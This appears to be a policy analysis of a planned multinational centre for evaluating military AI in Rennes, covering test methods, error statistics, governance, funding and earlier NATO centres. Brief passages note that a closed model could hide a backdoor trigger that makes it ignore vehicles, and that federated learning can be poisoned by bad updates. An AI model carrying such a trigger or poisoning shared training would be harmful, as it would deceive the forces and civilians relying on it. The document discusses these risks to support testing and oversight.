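Supporters answer that armies already use AI in war. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après l'Iran et l'Ukraine, l'Europe entre dans l'ère de la guerre augmentée* (2026) describes the use of AI in Iran and on the Ukrainian front as an acceleration that directly concerns European security. Supporters see shared evaluation as a form of restraint, because Germany or Poland would still buy such systems if they stayed out of ICAID, but would have fewer people to ask about the systems' faults.

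The ICRC's recommendations support part of this. The ICRC wants rigorous tests in conditions that resemble war, with realistic civilian behaviour and a check for automation bias. Hardly any small army can organise such tests alone.

AI might also prevent some mistakes. The analysts at Minab missed publicly available information about the school, and a program that compared every target with public maps could have flagged it. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The ICRC itself suggests tools that recognise protected emblems or warn forces that civilians are present.

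The ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, is sceptical that technology will make war cleaner. In an ICRC statement to the UN Security Council, she recalled that promoters once presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She sees no better outcomes for civilians in today's most technologically advanced conflicts, though that comparison cannot separate the technology's effect from commanders' choices. But the history of blinding lasers does favour restraint, because states banned them in 1995, before armies had come to depend on them.

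Whether the centre makes military AI safer depends on what its evaluators are allowed to do. It would be a safeguard if they could tell five ministries that a product is unsafe. If they can only help the ministries buy faster, the centre could do harm, because officers would trust a product more after it had passed through the centre.

### What the founding texts would need to contain

Public descriptions of ICAID put little emphasis on limits. The Express Tribune and Le Monde Informatique did not include human control or humanitarian law among the aims they listed, and Euronews and Boero did not mention either in their short summaries of the project. The planned work on reliability in sensitive decisions comes closest.

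This may only reflect what journalists chose to report. AMIAD certainly knows the issue, as its technical deputy director, Alain Droniou, discussed it with Thierry two weeks before the announcement. But the agency's own policy will not bind the other members of ICAID, so the partners would need to write their limits into the founding texts. Drawing on the ICRC's recommendations, those limits could include:

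- A purpose clause that puts human control and humanitarian law beside faster adoption, so that staff can cite it when the two conflict.
- A duty to evaluate the officer and the software together. A trial could slip a school into a list of targets and record how many officers notice.
- A requirement that systems show how old their data is and let users challenge a recommendation. The note from 2019 would have been of some use in Minab if it had appeared on the screen.
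- A right for the centre to give every member an unfavourable result, even about a French product, and to repeat its evaluation after a major update.
- Access to the technical findings for the lawyers who carry out each member's weapons review, and at least one post for a lawyer among the 34.
- A duty on members to report serious errors from operations, and a rule that a good result in Rennes never relieves a commander or a government of responsibility.

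The purpose clause should be easy to agree on, since France already has such a policy and all five countries are bound by the same law of war. The duty to report errors will be much harder. A government that tells four others about a strike on the wrong building gives them evidence against itself, and may reveal a weakness in a system it still uses. The members could begin with near misses and mistakes in exercises, which involve no deaths and fewer secrets.

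## Can common tests make allied AI reliable and compatible?

Common tests could let a Polish officer find out how often a French program is wrong without relying on the French army's opinion. ICAID's members would test their software the same way and share the results. Armies can already do this with simpler equipment, since a steel plate that stops a certain bullet in France will stop it in Poland too. But an AI program's error rate depends on where and how an army uses it, so a figure from a French test may be badly wrong in Poland.

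### How an army evaluates an AI system

Evaluators start by defining the task and the conditions of use, which engineers call the *operational design domain*, because an error rate means little without this definition. For a program that detects vehicles in drone images, the domain might be armoured vehicles in daylight, seen by one type of camera from no higher than 1,000 metres.

Airliners fly known routes under strict rules, so their operating conditions hardly change. In war, the enemy deliberately changes the conditions in which AI has to work, according to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by specialists from defence ministries, arms companies and research institutes. In one of its examples, software on a fighter aircraft has learned to recognise anti-aircraft missile batteries. The enemy covers the batteries with vegetation overnight,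 and the next day the software no longer detects them.

The evaluators then need test images that the developers have not used for training, because a program may have memorised the training images. Specialists mark every vehicle in the test images by hand. A good test set includes tractors and other things that look like a tank from above, and many images with no vehicles in them.

The program can miss a vehicle in these images or raise a false alert. It usually gives each object a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that people have chosen. With a lower threshold, it finds more vehicles but also raises more false alerts.

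Evaluators also try to make the program fail, for example by blurring the images, adding smoke, hiding half of each vehicle, or designing a paint pattern that fools the software. The European Defence Agency includes deliberate errors and simulated attacks among its ways to measure trustworthiness. Yet its white paper calls painting tanks pink to confuse AI "a very remote concern" while land vehicles still cannot drive themselves cross-country without GPS. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example of the camouflaged missile batteries.

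Laboratory results may not hold in the field, partly because developers often have to shrink a model to fit the small computer on a drone, which can change its answers. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* summarises a 2026 report by GICAT, the French industry association for land defence, which calls for testing the system soldiers will use rather than a laboratory prototype. Soldiers should also take part in the tests. A trial with analysts can measure how many wrong alerts they reject, and how many correct ones they ignore because they have stopped trusting the program.

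After an army puts a program into service, monitoring software can compare new images with the training images and warn if they look different. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three such open-source tools and found a trade-off between detecting changes well and responding quickly. This trade-off is a problem for small drones, which have little spare computing power.

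### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, an army tests a program on 10,000 drone images, of which 100 contain a military vehicle. The program detects 95% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other images. A partner then uses it on different terrain, where it detects 85% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the other images.

| | First army | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles detected | 95 | 85 |
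| Vehicles missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alerts | 198 | 495 |
| All alerts | 293 | 580 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 32% | about 15% |

Two thirds of the first army's alerts are false, even with a detection rate of 95%, because 2% of the 9,900 images without vehicles is about twice as many as 95% of the 100 with them. The program could still be very useful, since analysts would look at 293 images instead of 10,000. The partner's analysts would look at almost twice as many alerts and find ten fewer vehicles.

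The share of correct alerts also depends on how common the vehicles are. If half of the 10,000 images contained one, the first army's program would raise 4,750 true alerts and 100 false ones, so about 98% of its alerts would be right. A supplier could therefore impress a buyer by choosing test images that mostly contain vehicles. A common test should report the detection rate and the false-alert rate separately, so that each army can work out what share of alerts would be right on its own front.

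Small tests are also imprecise. If a program detects 95 vehicles out of 100, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. A program that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. That chance falls below 5% at 299 trials, so an army needs about 300 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If the program fails once, the army needs about 475 trials in total. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

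The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames from one flight over the same three trucks are closer to three trials than to 300. And the result applies only to the conditions tested. An army that wanted this assurance for forest, town and open country, in summer and winter, would need 300 trials for each of the six combinations, or 1,800 in all. With a planned minimum of 34 people, ICAID could do this for very few products.

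### What happens when the conditions change

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from research on clearing landmines. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of image-recognition software to find replicas of two types of mine in photographs from Italy, then tested each version on other Italian photographs and on photographs from the United States. They scored each version from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding the mines, marking their positions correctly and avoiding false alerts.

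All 35 programs did worse on the American images than on the Italian ones. The program with the best Italian score fell from 0.908 to 0.470, and the share of mines it found dropped from 85% to 40%. RF-DETR-Large scored slightly lower on the Italian images, at 0.880, but fell only to 0.799 on the American ones. A buyer who saw only the Italian results would have chosen the wrong program for the American site.

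Two versions of an older design, Faster R-CNN, also did fairly well on the American images, but they processed only about 50 images a second on a data-centre chip, compared with 400 for the program that won in Italy. The more robust software might therefore be too slow for an army that needs to run it on a small drone.

One program, D-FINE-XLarge, raised fewer false alerts in the United States, where 98% of its detections were correct, than in Italy, where 91% were. But it found only 36% of the mines in the United States, compared with 76% in Italy. Evaluators who looked only at false alerts would think the program had improved, even though the mines it missed would put anyone crossing the field in much greater danger.

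The American images differed from the Italian ones in camera angle, distance, slope and the appearance of the mines, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss the terrain caused. A Polish army using French software would probably face a similar mix of changes.

Labels can affect test scores as much as terrain does. Lekhak and colleagues had corrected an older set of labels that left out some mines, marked mines where there were none, and treated partly visible ones inconsistently. The same detections from five programs scored an average of 87.5% on the Italian test images with the new labels and 43.0% with the old ones. In the American images, the names of the two types of mine were also swapped in the old labels. Undoing the swap raised the average score from about 10% to 38%.

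ICAID could prevent such gaps between allied armies fairly cheaply with a common labelling guide, which would not require anyone to share a secret.

In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather and supplied six detection models and mixed-weather test sets to measure performance outside the training conditions. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) examines how well CLIP, a model that links images with text, recognises partly hidden vehicles. Earlier studies found that CLIP handles some changes better than older models do, but its performance still drops sharply when someone alters the images in targeted ways.

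Two armies using the same camera on the same terrain may still need different results because they have different rules of engagement, the orders governing when soldiers may use force. A unit watching for drones over an airfield may accept ten false alerts for every real one if an operator only has to look at a screen, but a unit choosing artillery targets near a town can accept far fewer. The two units would set different alert thresholds, so a common test should report errors at several thresholds.

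#### Language models

Language models are harder to test because the way people present a task affects the answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces, though newer models may do better. Staff officers often give instructions in pieces, adding a constraint when a bridge closes or a unit reports late. A test that uses only complete questions could therefore overestimate how well a model would perform for them.

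There is much less public evidence on language models in real staff work. A NATO research group aims to create a standard framework for assessing them, according to *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, a description by Belgium's Royal Military Academy.

Neutral tests would help check suppliers' claims. According to Theatrum Belli, the GICAT report suggests that ten people using ANTICIPE, a planning assistant from the French company Thales, rivalled the headquarters of roughly a thousand people in Brunssum during a NATO exercise in October 2023. Thales representatives helped write the report. An evaluator would want to know who judged the two groups, whether they had the same information and tasks, and how many of the assistant's suggestions were wrong, and would also want to see the result repeated in other exercises.

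### What NATO, the EU and governments have produced

NATO's 2021 principle of reliability requires the allies to test an AI system's safety, security and robustness for a defined use throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. The allies agree on this principle but have been slow to develop a certificate based on it.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The board's published terms still describe what NATO bodies must do with the standard "once issued", so the board has probably missed its deadline by a wide margin, although it may have circulated drafts inside the alliance.

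Even a finished standard would not do what ICAID promises. NATO describes it as a process standard, meaning it would set out how to develop and manage an AI system. An inspector might check that the developers recorded where their data came from and named someone responsible for the system. A system could pass this check and still fail to detect half the tanks in a snowy forest. NATO's own organisations would have to follow the standard, but national governments could choose whether to use it.

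In its 2024 strategy, NATO wanted allied facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use. But it said it needed to understand better which testers, laboratories and certification bodies existed. ICAID could usefully begin by compiling a list of these for its own members.

NATO's plans for buying equipment go further. NATO's *Innovation and technology* describes a 2025 plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months, partly by creating NATO standards of approval. In 2026 the allies also announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems that NATO has tested. Drone detection suits a common test because the task is narrow and evaluators can fly real drones. Evaluators would still have to repeat it in different weather and with different drones.

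The EU has produced advice so far. A European Defence Agency white paper lists properties that evaluators can measure and recommends supplier-neutral evaluations and a common database of European AI risks. The agency describes the paper as "food for thought", and neither armies nor suppliers have to follow it. In May 2025 the agency also published a factsheet on a strategy for defence testing from 2025 to 2035.

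National governments have their own testing methods. In a guidebook, the US Department of Defense (2025) asks testers to join a project early, because developers keep revising a model and need repeated evaluations. It also recommends mathematical proofs to complement physical tests. A proof can sometimes show that a program will never send a drone outside a set area, but not that a blurred shape is a tank.

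AMIAD chaired a discussion on evaluating and qualifying AI models at the French Ministry of Defence's military talks in February 2025. According to the ministry, the speakers came from Thales, the AI company Numalis and the research institute SystemX. The Thales speaker, Fateh Kaakai, also co-wrote the European white paper with employees of Airbus, MBDA and other arms companies. It makes sense to involve companies because they know their systems best, but they are helping to design the tests that their products will have to pass. ICAID could bring in more of the officers who will rely on the results.

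Broad principles are the easier part of common testing. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, reported that even experts from the United States and China have discussed common principles for testing military AI. France and the four countries that have declared their intention to join ICAID should be able to go further if they can agree on what to show one another.

### Secret data, closed models and constant updates

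Military test images can reveal where drones have flown, how sharp their cameras are and what analysts look for. According to the European Defence Agency, military data are also often scarce and incomplete, and a mission in a new environment can make existing data obsolete.

Sharing the images can also spoil the test. A developer who obtains them can train the program on them, and it will then score very well without being any better in the field. Evaluators would therefore have to keep a common test set hidden from suppliers and replace it regularly.

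Computer-generated images can fill some of the gaps. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses them to train detection software, with prompts that include snow, mud, dust storms, night vision and blurred surveillance footage. Generated images are better suited to training than to a final test, because a generator may leave out the unusual details that cause errors in real life. If the same generator supplied both the training and test images, the software might score well only because it had learned patterns peculiar to that generator.

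If a supplier keeps its model secret, evaluators can still test it on images and count the errors, but they cannot inspect the training data. They would also struggle to find a hidden trigger, such as a symbol that makes the model ignore a vehicle. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, as some American models do, the supplier may change it after the test. If the army has its own copy, evaluators can record a digital fingerprint of the file and later check that the unit is using the version they tested.

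Frequent updates can make even an honest test result out of date. The European Defence Agency expects that armies will sometimes have to update a model overnight, for example after an enemy camouflages its missile batteries. That leaves no time to repeat the whole evaluation, so the agency proposes incremental qualification, in which evaluators approve changes step by step. They could rerun older tests automatically to check that the program still finds uncovered batteries, add new tests with camouflaged ones, and keep the previous version ready in case the update fails.

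GICAT's members also want this step-by-step approval, according to Theatrum Belli. They have a commercial interest in selling sooner, but they are right that a full certificate can arrive too late. Partners would have to decide how much evidence is enough for one night. If France updated a program at midnight and a Swedish unit depended on it at dawn, the Swedes would at least need to know about the change and be able to refuse it.

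General-purpose models require more testing because they have no fixed task. An officer can use the same language model to summarise a report, translate an intercepted message and suggest a route for a convoy. A model that summarises well may still plan routes badly. The European Defence Agency wants a standard framework for testing such models that covers accuracy, transparency, robustness and compliance with the law. ICAID would probably do better to test particular uses. For summaries, it could insert a crucial "not" in each of several hundred reports and count how often the model drops it.

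### Testing without pooling the data

Partners can sometimes train a shared model without sending their data abroad. In *federated learning*, each country trains a copy of the same model on its own computers, using its own data. It then sends the changes in the model's numbers to a coordinator, who averages them and sends back an improved model. The countries repeat this many times.

The French company AI Verse and the Swedish company Scaleout are trying to combine federated learning with computer-generated images, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. AI Verse generates labelled battlefield images that imitate particular sensors, including infrared cameras. These would train a first model before enough real footage exists. Scaleout, which grew out of Uppsala University, would then use federated learning to improve the model at the sites where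 forces collect their footage. NATO's innovation accelerator selected both companies in 2025, before they formed their partnership.

The idea suits counter-drone software, since real footage is often secret and too large to send over a weak connection. But the account relies on company statements and gives no error rates. AI Verse says organisations working in Ukraine use or test its images, but this does not show how much the images help. The partners in Rennes could ask for a comparison of three models on the same hidden footage: one trained only on generated images, one improved by a single country with its own data, and one improved by both countries together.

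Federated learning does not make the data completely safe. An attacker who sees the changes to a model can sometimes work out what was in the training images. A participant can also damage the shared model by sending bad changes, either deliberately or by mistake, for example if its staff labelled trucks as tanks. Encryption and checks on each contribution reduce these risks but make the system slower and more complicated.

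ICAID has more use for federated *testing* because it will not build AI services. It could send every ministry the same test program and labelling guide. Each ministry would run the test on its own secret images and report only the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alerts. The supplier would have to allow its model to run on the ministries' computers, but the ministries would not have to show one another their images.

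Test results can still reveal secrets. In the illustrative example, the two armies together detected 180 of 200 vehicles, or 90%. This average does not show that the program missed 15 vehicles on the partner's terrain, which is what the partner most needs to know. Separate results for each army would be much more useful, but would also show an enemy where to hide its vehicles. The members might publish the method and restrict the detailed results to the forces that use the program.

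The members would also have to trust each ministry to include difficult images. ICAID could check this with a small unclassified set of images that every country labels and uses to test its AI. If Italian specialists marked half-hidden trucks and German ones did not, the difference would show up before either country ran tests on its secret images.

### What a common result could guarantee

Two programs can both be reliable and still work badly together. If French software marks a truck as "military" and a Polish system displays it as "hostile", the Polish officer gets the wrong message even though the detection was right. Confidence scores can also differ in meaning. A score of 0.9 should mean that the program is right nine times out of ten, but many programs are overconfident, so one supplier's 0.9 may be only as reliable as another's 0.7. Evaluators can check this by counting how many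 detections with a given score were right.

NATO already sets many of the technical rules that systems need to exchange data. Its January 2026 digital strategy calls for standard labels and tags, and for rules that machines can read and test. NATO says the strategy is normally advisory but becomes mandatory for countries that join a network for a NATO-led operation. ICAID should therefore use NATO's formats and test whether recipients understand the data as the sender intended. It could send 500 French detections to a Polish headquarters and ask the officers there what each one means and what they would do next.

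Le Monde Informatique reported that partners need sufficient guarantees that an AI system's results are reliable. A common test can show only that a particular version of a program made a certain number of errors on a certain task, under conditions the partners agreed on. A useful record would also state the camera, terrain, weather, threshold, labelling rules, number of independent trials and date. With this information, a Swedish officer could see that nobody had tested a French program in snow, and a buyer could compare two products fairly.

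No test can guarantee the same error rate in another country, after an update or against an enemy who has found a new way to hide. A test also can't show that an attack would be lawful, so each country would still need its own legal review. The allies should treat a result from Rennes as a reason to try a program themselves, and should shorten their own evaluation where the test conditions match their own. The Swedish army, for example, might run a few hundred independent trials in its own forests before a unit relied on the program.

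Forces also have to prepare for the failures that tests do not find. A RAND Europe study in UNIDIR's *AISE26 Posters Presentations* (2026) found that current rules for military AI concentrate on technical solutions such as testing and pay too little attention to resilience. ICAID's common tests could include an exercise in which the software fails halfway through without warning. The centre could then measure how long the officers take to notice and whether they can finish the job without the software.

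## Will the partners turn their intentions into staff, money and a legal basis?

ICAID will probably open in 2027 but is unlikely to have its full staff and programme by the end of that year. France can supply a building in Rennes and 17 people by itself. Everything else depends on Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, and so far only France has spoken publicly about their plans.

The dpa report in onvista and the Anadolu report in The Express Tribune both rely on the French ministry for the four declarations, and neither quotes an official from the other countries. Neither the German nor the Polish government appears to have published a statement. Their silence is weak evidence of reluctance, since few defence ministries would issue a press release about four or five posts. But nobody outside the negotiations knows how many people each government has in mind, or whether its finance ministry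 is aware of the project.

### What the partners have and what they may want

ICDS describes military AI adoption across European NATO countries as uneven. The four partners differ in money, experience and proximity to Russia, so they will probably want different things from the centre.

#### Germany

Germany has by far the most money. In 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its limit on public debt, and it planned to spend about €108 billion on defence in 2026, including a special fund. That figure does not show how much would go to AI.

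The German army set out its ideas on AI in a 2019 position paper. Since then the work has spread across several organisations, including the cyber command, the procurement office and BWI, the state-owned company that runs much of the armed forces' IT. In 2023 Germany chose Helsing and the Swedish company Saab to equip some of its Eurofighter aircraft with electronic warfare systems that use AI to analyse enemy radar. A later project, Uranos KI, combines data from drones and other sensors to watch the ground in front of the German brigade in Lithuania.

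Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools and could clearly use shared test methods. It may also want a say in how France judges Arcadia and its German rivals. It has little need for ICAID's advice on setting up an AI programme, and would lose less than the other three if it left the centre.

#### Poland

Poland is probably in the greatest hurry. It borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and about twenty Russian drones entered its airspace in one night in September 2025. It planned to spend about 200 billion zloty (roughly €47 billion) on defence in 2026, or 4.8% of GDP, one of the highest shares in NATO.

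The Polish defence ministry has an AI strategy that runs to 2039, and its cyber command has a centre for putting AI into service. WB Group, a private company, makes attack drones and Topaz, a fire-control system that Polish artillery uses. Poland also hosts the joint NATO centre with Ukraine in Bydgoszcz, so it could bring recent lessons from the war to Rennes.

In return, Poland may want quick, practical answers, such as which drone detectors work in fog. It would be disappointed if the centre spent its first year on definitions. Poland signed a friendship treaty with France in Nancy in May 2025, but the United States is its most important ally, and President Karol Nawrocki, who often opposes the government, puts great weight on that alliance. The Polish government will therefore find ICAID easier to defend at home if the founding texts describe it as a future NATO body.

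#### Italy

Italy spent about €45 billion on defence in 2025, by NATO's count. The state owns about 30% of Leonardo, the country's largest defence company. Leonardo has had its own supercomputer in Genoa since 2020, and in November 2025 it presented Michelangelo Dome, a planned air defence system that would use AI to link radars, satellites and weapons. Italy's 2025 AI law does not cover defence, so the armed forces largely set their own rules.

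Italy could contribute experience of simulation, since it hosts NATO's simulation centre in Rome. Simulation would let ICAID test a planning tool on a thousand invented supply crises in a week, which would be impossible in an exercise with real trucks. Italy probably also wants to stop France and Germany from settling the European requirements for military AI between themselves. Leonardo would have to meet those requirements, and Italy could see the drafts early by sending only four or five officers.

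#### Sweden

Sweden has the smallest defence budget of the four, about 175 billion kronor (roughly €16 billion) in 2026, but it has a strong aircraft industry and a good defence research agency, FOI. In May and June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from Helsing, on board. Over three flights, Centaur carried out manoeuvres for long-range air combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Saab and the Swedish armed forces have also developed software that lets soldiers control a swarm of drones.

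Sweden joined NATO only in March 2024, after other countries had founded most of the alliance's specialised centres. ICAID offers it the chance to be a founding member and to have forests, snow and long winter nights included in the test conditions from the beginning. Sweden may find it hard to spare staff, because its forces are growing quickly and an engineer sent to Rennes for three years would be unavailable for work on the Gripen or the drone swarm.

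Each of the five countries has at least one company that could gain or lose from common tests. Germany and Sweden share an interest in Helsing, because Saab bought about 5% of it in 2023. These commercial interests will slow the negotiations, but they also offer some protection against biased tests. For example, Italian officers would quickly notice if Leonardo's products were bound to fail a French test.

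### Britain and the other interested countries

Le Monde Informatique did not name the six allied countries that had shown interest before the conference. If the four that declared an intention in Rennes were all among them, the other two were not ready to do even that.

Britain, which backed the NATO version according to La Lettre, may be one of the two. The dpa and Anadolu reports on the conference do not make clear whether Britain declined, asked for time or sent only an observer.

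Britain's recent policy suggests some reasons for it to wait. The government calls its defence policy "NATO first", which fits a NATO-accredited centre better than one without accreditation. Talks on British participation in the EU's SAFE loans failed in November 2025 over how much Britain should pay. ICAID's five likely founders all belong to the EU, and Britain may want to be sure that the centre will not become an EU project in which Britain has a lesser role.

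French leadership is unlikely to keep partners from committing. Britain is one of the 15 members of the French-led NATO space centre in Toulouse, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation.

Britain would be a valuable member. It published a defence AI strategy and set up a Defence AI Centre in 2022, and its 2025 defence review planned to link its sensors and weapons through a "digital targeting web" by 2027. Its forces are also among Europe's largest users of American software, so British officers could tell the other members how it performs. But if Britain joined in 2028, it would have to accept rules that others had written or ask five governments to reopen them.

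### What the founding texts must settle

The partners first have to choose a legal form. A treaty would bind them firmly and could make ICAID an international organisation, able to sign contracts and employ people in its own name. But parliaments would probably have to approve it, and in Poland the president would have to ratify it. Five ratifications could easily take two years.

A memorandum of understanding between defence ministries is much faster, because ministers can usually sign it without a parliamentary vote. But it normally creates no organisation with legal rights of its own, so someone else would have to rent the offices, buy the computers and own the test guides. The French ministry could do this, but ICAID would then legally be a French office with foreign guests. The partners almost have to choose a memorandum to meet the 2027 timetable, though they could replace it with something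 stronger later.

#### Votes and posts

France is due to fill 17 of at least 34 posts. If votes were allocated in proportion to posts, the other countries could not outvote France, and France would need only one partner's support to win a vote. If each of the five countries had one vote, three partners could outvote France, which would be paying for half the staff. The partners may prefer unanimity, as NATO does, but then any government could block a test report that embarrassed its own industry.

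Different decisions could follow different voting rules. Unanimity makes sense for setting the budget and admitting new members, since both affect what each government pays and whom it has to trust. Members should not vote on test results, so that a minister who objected to a bad result could not suppress it.

The director will probably be French. Estonia has always supplied the director of the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and Finland has done the same at the hybrid threats centre in Helsinki. The partners would do better to bargain for the posts of deputy director and head of evaluation, who would decide what the tests measure.

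The texts also need a rule for allocating posts as more countries join. If ten countries joined and the number of foreign posts stayed at 17, they would average fewer than two people each in Rennes. Large members could ask for more posts, while small ones might share one, with their officers serving in turn.

#### Money

The sums are small. If each member of staff costs €150,000 a year, including housing and travel, the 34 would cost €5.1 million a year, and a partner with four people would pay €600,000. Offices, computers and trials might add a few million. That is a negligible amount for Germany, which has a budget above €100 billion.

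ICAID could follow the pattern of NATO-accredited centres, with each government paying its own people and France providing the building. The partners would then share only the remaining costs, either equally or according to the number of posts. Large trials need a separate rule, because a month of drone flights in northern Sweden could cost more than the centre's offices do in a year. It would be fairest for the countries that want a trial to pay for it, provided the others can buy the results.

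#### Secrets

European governments already have agreements for exchanging classified information, many of them between two countries. These generally forbid the recipient to pass a document on without the consent of the country that produced it. That would be awkward in an office shared by several countries, where a German major could show a test result to a French colleague but might need permission from Berlin before an Italian colleague could see it.

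The founding texts could create a single category of information that all members may read, and leave anything more sensitive to smaller groups. They would also have to specify who clears staff for access, who runs the secure network and what happens when a country leaves. Sweden has a further problem, because its constitution gives the public access to documents that authorities hold unless a secrecy law covers them. Swedish law protects defence secrets, but the Swedish government's lawyers will want to know how it applies to a draft that a Swedish officer writes in Rennes.

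#### The status of the staff

Immunities may be easier to settle than they sound, because all five countries are parties to a 1951 agreement on the status of NATO members' forces in one another's territory. If a Polish officer on duty in Rennes causes a traffic accident, Poland has the first right to try the officer. France has the first right in most other cases. France also cannot tax the officer's Polish salary. The agreement covers military personnel and civilians who accompany a force, whether or not NATO recognises the office where they work.

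It would not give the centre itself immunity, and it would not help a university researcher on a short contract or a company engineer. ICAID could begin with officers and ministry officials and deal with such cases later.

#### Outsiders

If the partners invite Ukraine, a similar agreement between NATO members and the alliance's partner countries could cover Ukrainian officers in France. The partners would also have to decide whether Ukraine gets a vote and which test results it may see.

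ICAID needs clearer limits on its dealings with companies. It has to talk to the makers of modern AI to understand the technology, but it should not let them see a rival's results or the hidden test images. The texts could let company engineers explain their products and comment on draft methods, but bar them from the staff that scores the tests. Officers who leave ICAID for a supplier should have to wait a year or two before dealing with the centre again.

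### How three earlier centres began

France recently built a centre of roughly this size, the NATO Space Centre of Excellence in Toulouse. It sits beside the French space command and provides expertise on military operations in space. NATO chose the city in early 2021. Fifteen countries signed the founding memorandum on 18 January 2023, according to NATO Space COE (2026), and the alliance accredited the centre that July.

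The Toulouse centre declared full operational capability on 19 January 2026, when it opened its permanent building, according to the NATO Space COE. That was three years and a day after the signature and about five years after NATO chose the city. Air & Cosmos International had given 2025 as the target, with a staff of about fifty, so the centre was less than three weeks late. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2025) said the building would house 60 people.

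France can therefore keep to a timetable, but in Toulouse it allowed about three years after the signature. For ICAID it has allowed at most nine months, even if everyone signs in March 2027. If the Rennes centre took as long as the one in Toulouse, it would reach full capability in March 2030, the year of the ministry's readiness target.

The paperwork in Toulouse also took longer than the opening suggests. The centre was accredited before its members signed the functional memorandum with Allied Command Transformation, which they did only on 13 June 2025, according to NATO Space COE (2025). Defence Industry Europe's *Space Defence* had said that this memorandum would officially make the centre NATO-accredited. NATO seems able to be flexible about the order of its steps, which is mildly encouraging for a centre in Rennes that hopes to join the scheme late.

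Estonia took about four years to get its cyber defence centre accredited. It proposed the centre in 2004, soon after joining NATO. In 2007 large cyberattacks on Estonian banks, media and government websites gave the other allies a strong reason to care. Seven countries, including Germany and Italy, signed the memorandum on 14 May 2008, and NATO accredited the centre on 28 October. The centre planned for about 30 staff, roughly half of them Estonian, which is very close to the plan for Rennes.

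The hybrid threats centre in Helsinki is the best precedent for a quick start. It studies attacks short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation. The European Commission suggested such a centre in April 2016, and nine countries, including France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, signed a memorandum on 11 April 2017. Finland then passed a law that gave the centre a legal basis, and the centre began work on 1 September, less than five months after the signature. It started with about ten people and later grew to several dozen.

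| | Toulouse | Tallinn | Helsinki | Rennes (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Space | Cyber defence | Hybrid threats | AI |
| First step | Early 2021 | 2004 | April 2016 | By May 2026 |
| Founding memorandum | January 2023 | May 2008 | April 2017 | March 2027 at the earliest |
| First members | 15 | 7 | 9 | Probably 5 |
| Early or planned staff | 50 to 60 | About 30 | About 10 | At least 34 |
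| Next milestone | Accredited July 2023, full capability January 2026 | Accredited October 2008 | At work September 2017 | Opening in summer 2027, full capability by the end of 2027 |

If ICAID's members signed in March and moved as fast as the Helsinki centre's did, the centre in Rennes could open in August 2027. France could give it a legal basis through a short national law, as Finland did, but parliament would have to find time for the law in an election year. The comparison with Helsinki is a little optimistic, because much of that centre's work uses open information and it does not need secret test data.

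The Helsinki centre also shows that a centre can attract members without NATO accreditation, as it had 36 by 2025. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave it, along with dozens of other international bodies. The centre carried on because Finland and the other members pay for most of it. ICAID should likewise be able to survive the loss of any one partner except France.

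#### What a small staff can do

The centre in Tallinn has had far more influence than its size suggests. In 2009 it invited about twenty legal experts to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. They published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and a longer edition in 2017. The manual is not legally binding, and the experts wrote in a personal capacity, but government lawyers around the world now use it or dispute its conclusions. The centre also runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which teams defend simulated computer networks against live attacks. About 4,000 people from some 40 countries took part in 2024.

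In both cases the centre chose a problem that many governments shared, brought in outsiders to do most of the work and kept the project going. ICAID could do the same with a yearly trial in which companies and armies run their programs on the same hidden images, and thirty-four people are enough to organise it.

The *Tallinn Manual* took about four years, however, and the law changes slowly. A guide to testing military AI that took as long would describe outdated software. ICAID would have to publish short guides quickly and revise them often, which is harder when several governments want to approve the wording. The manual also had few competitors in 2009, while ICAID will have to compete for attention with NATO, the European Defence Agency and the members' own agencies.

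### What could delay the centre

The shortage of people is the most serious risk. Armed forces usually plan their postings many months ahead and move most officers in summer. A government that commits in March 2027 may already have decided where its AI specialists will spend the next two years. It could send someone temporarily or leave the place empty until summer 2028. France faces the same problem on a larger scale, since 17 people equal about 6% of the staff AMIAD hopes to have by the end of 2026.

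The plan may already have shrunk. In May, Defence24 expected about 50 staff, the same number as for Toulouse, but the minimum is now 34. The lower figure may reflect the loss of NATO's backing, a more modest programme or caution about what the partners would send.

#### The French election

France will elect a president in spring 2027, within weeks of the March meeting, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. The new president will take office in May and may call parliamentary elections for June. ICAID would then be opening as a new defence minister was starting the job.

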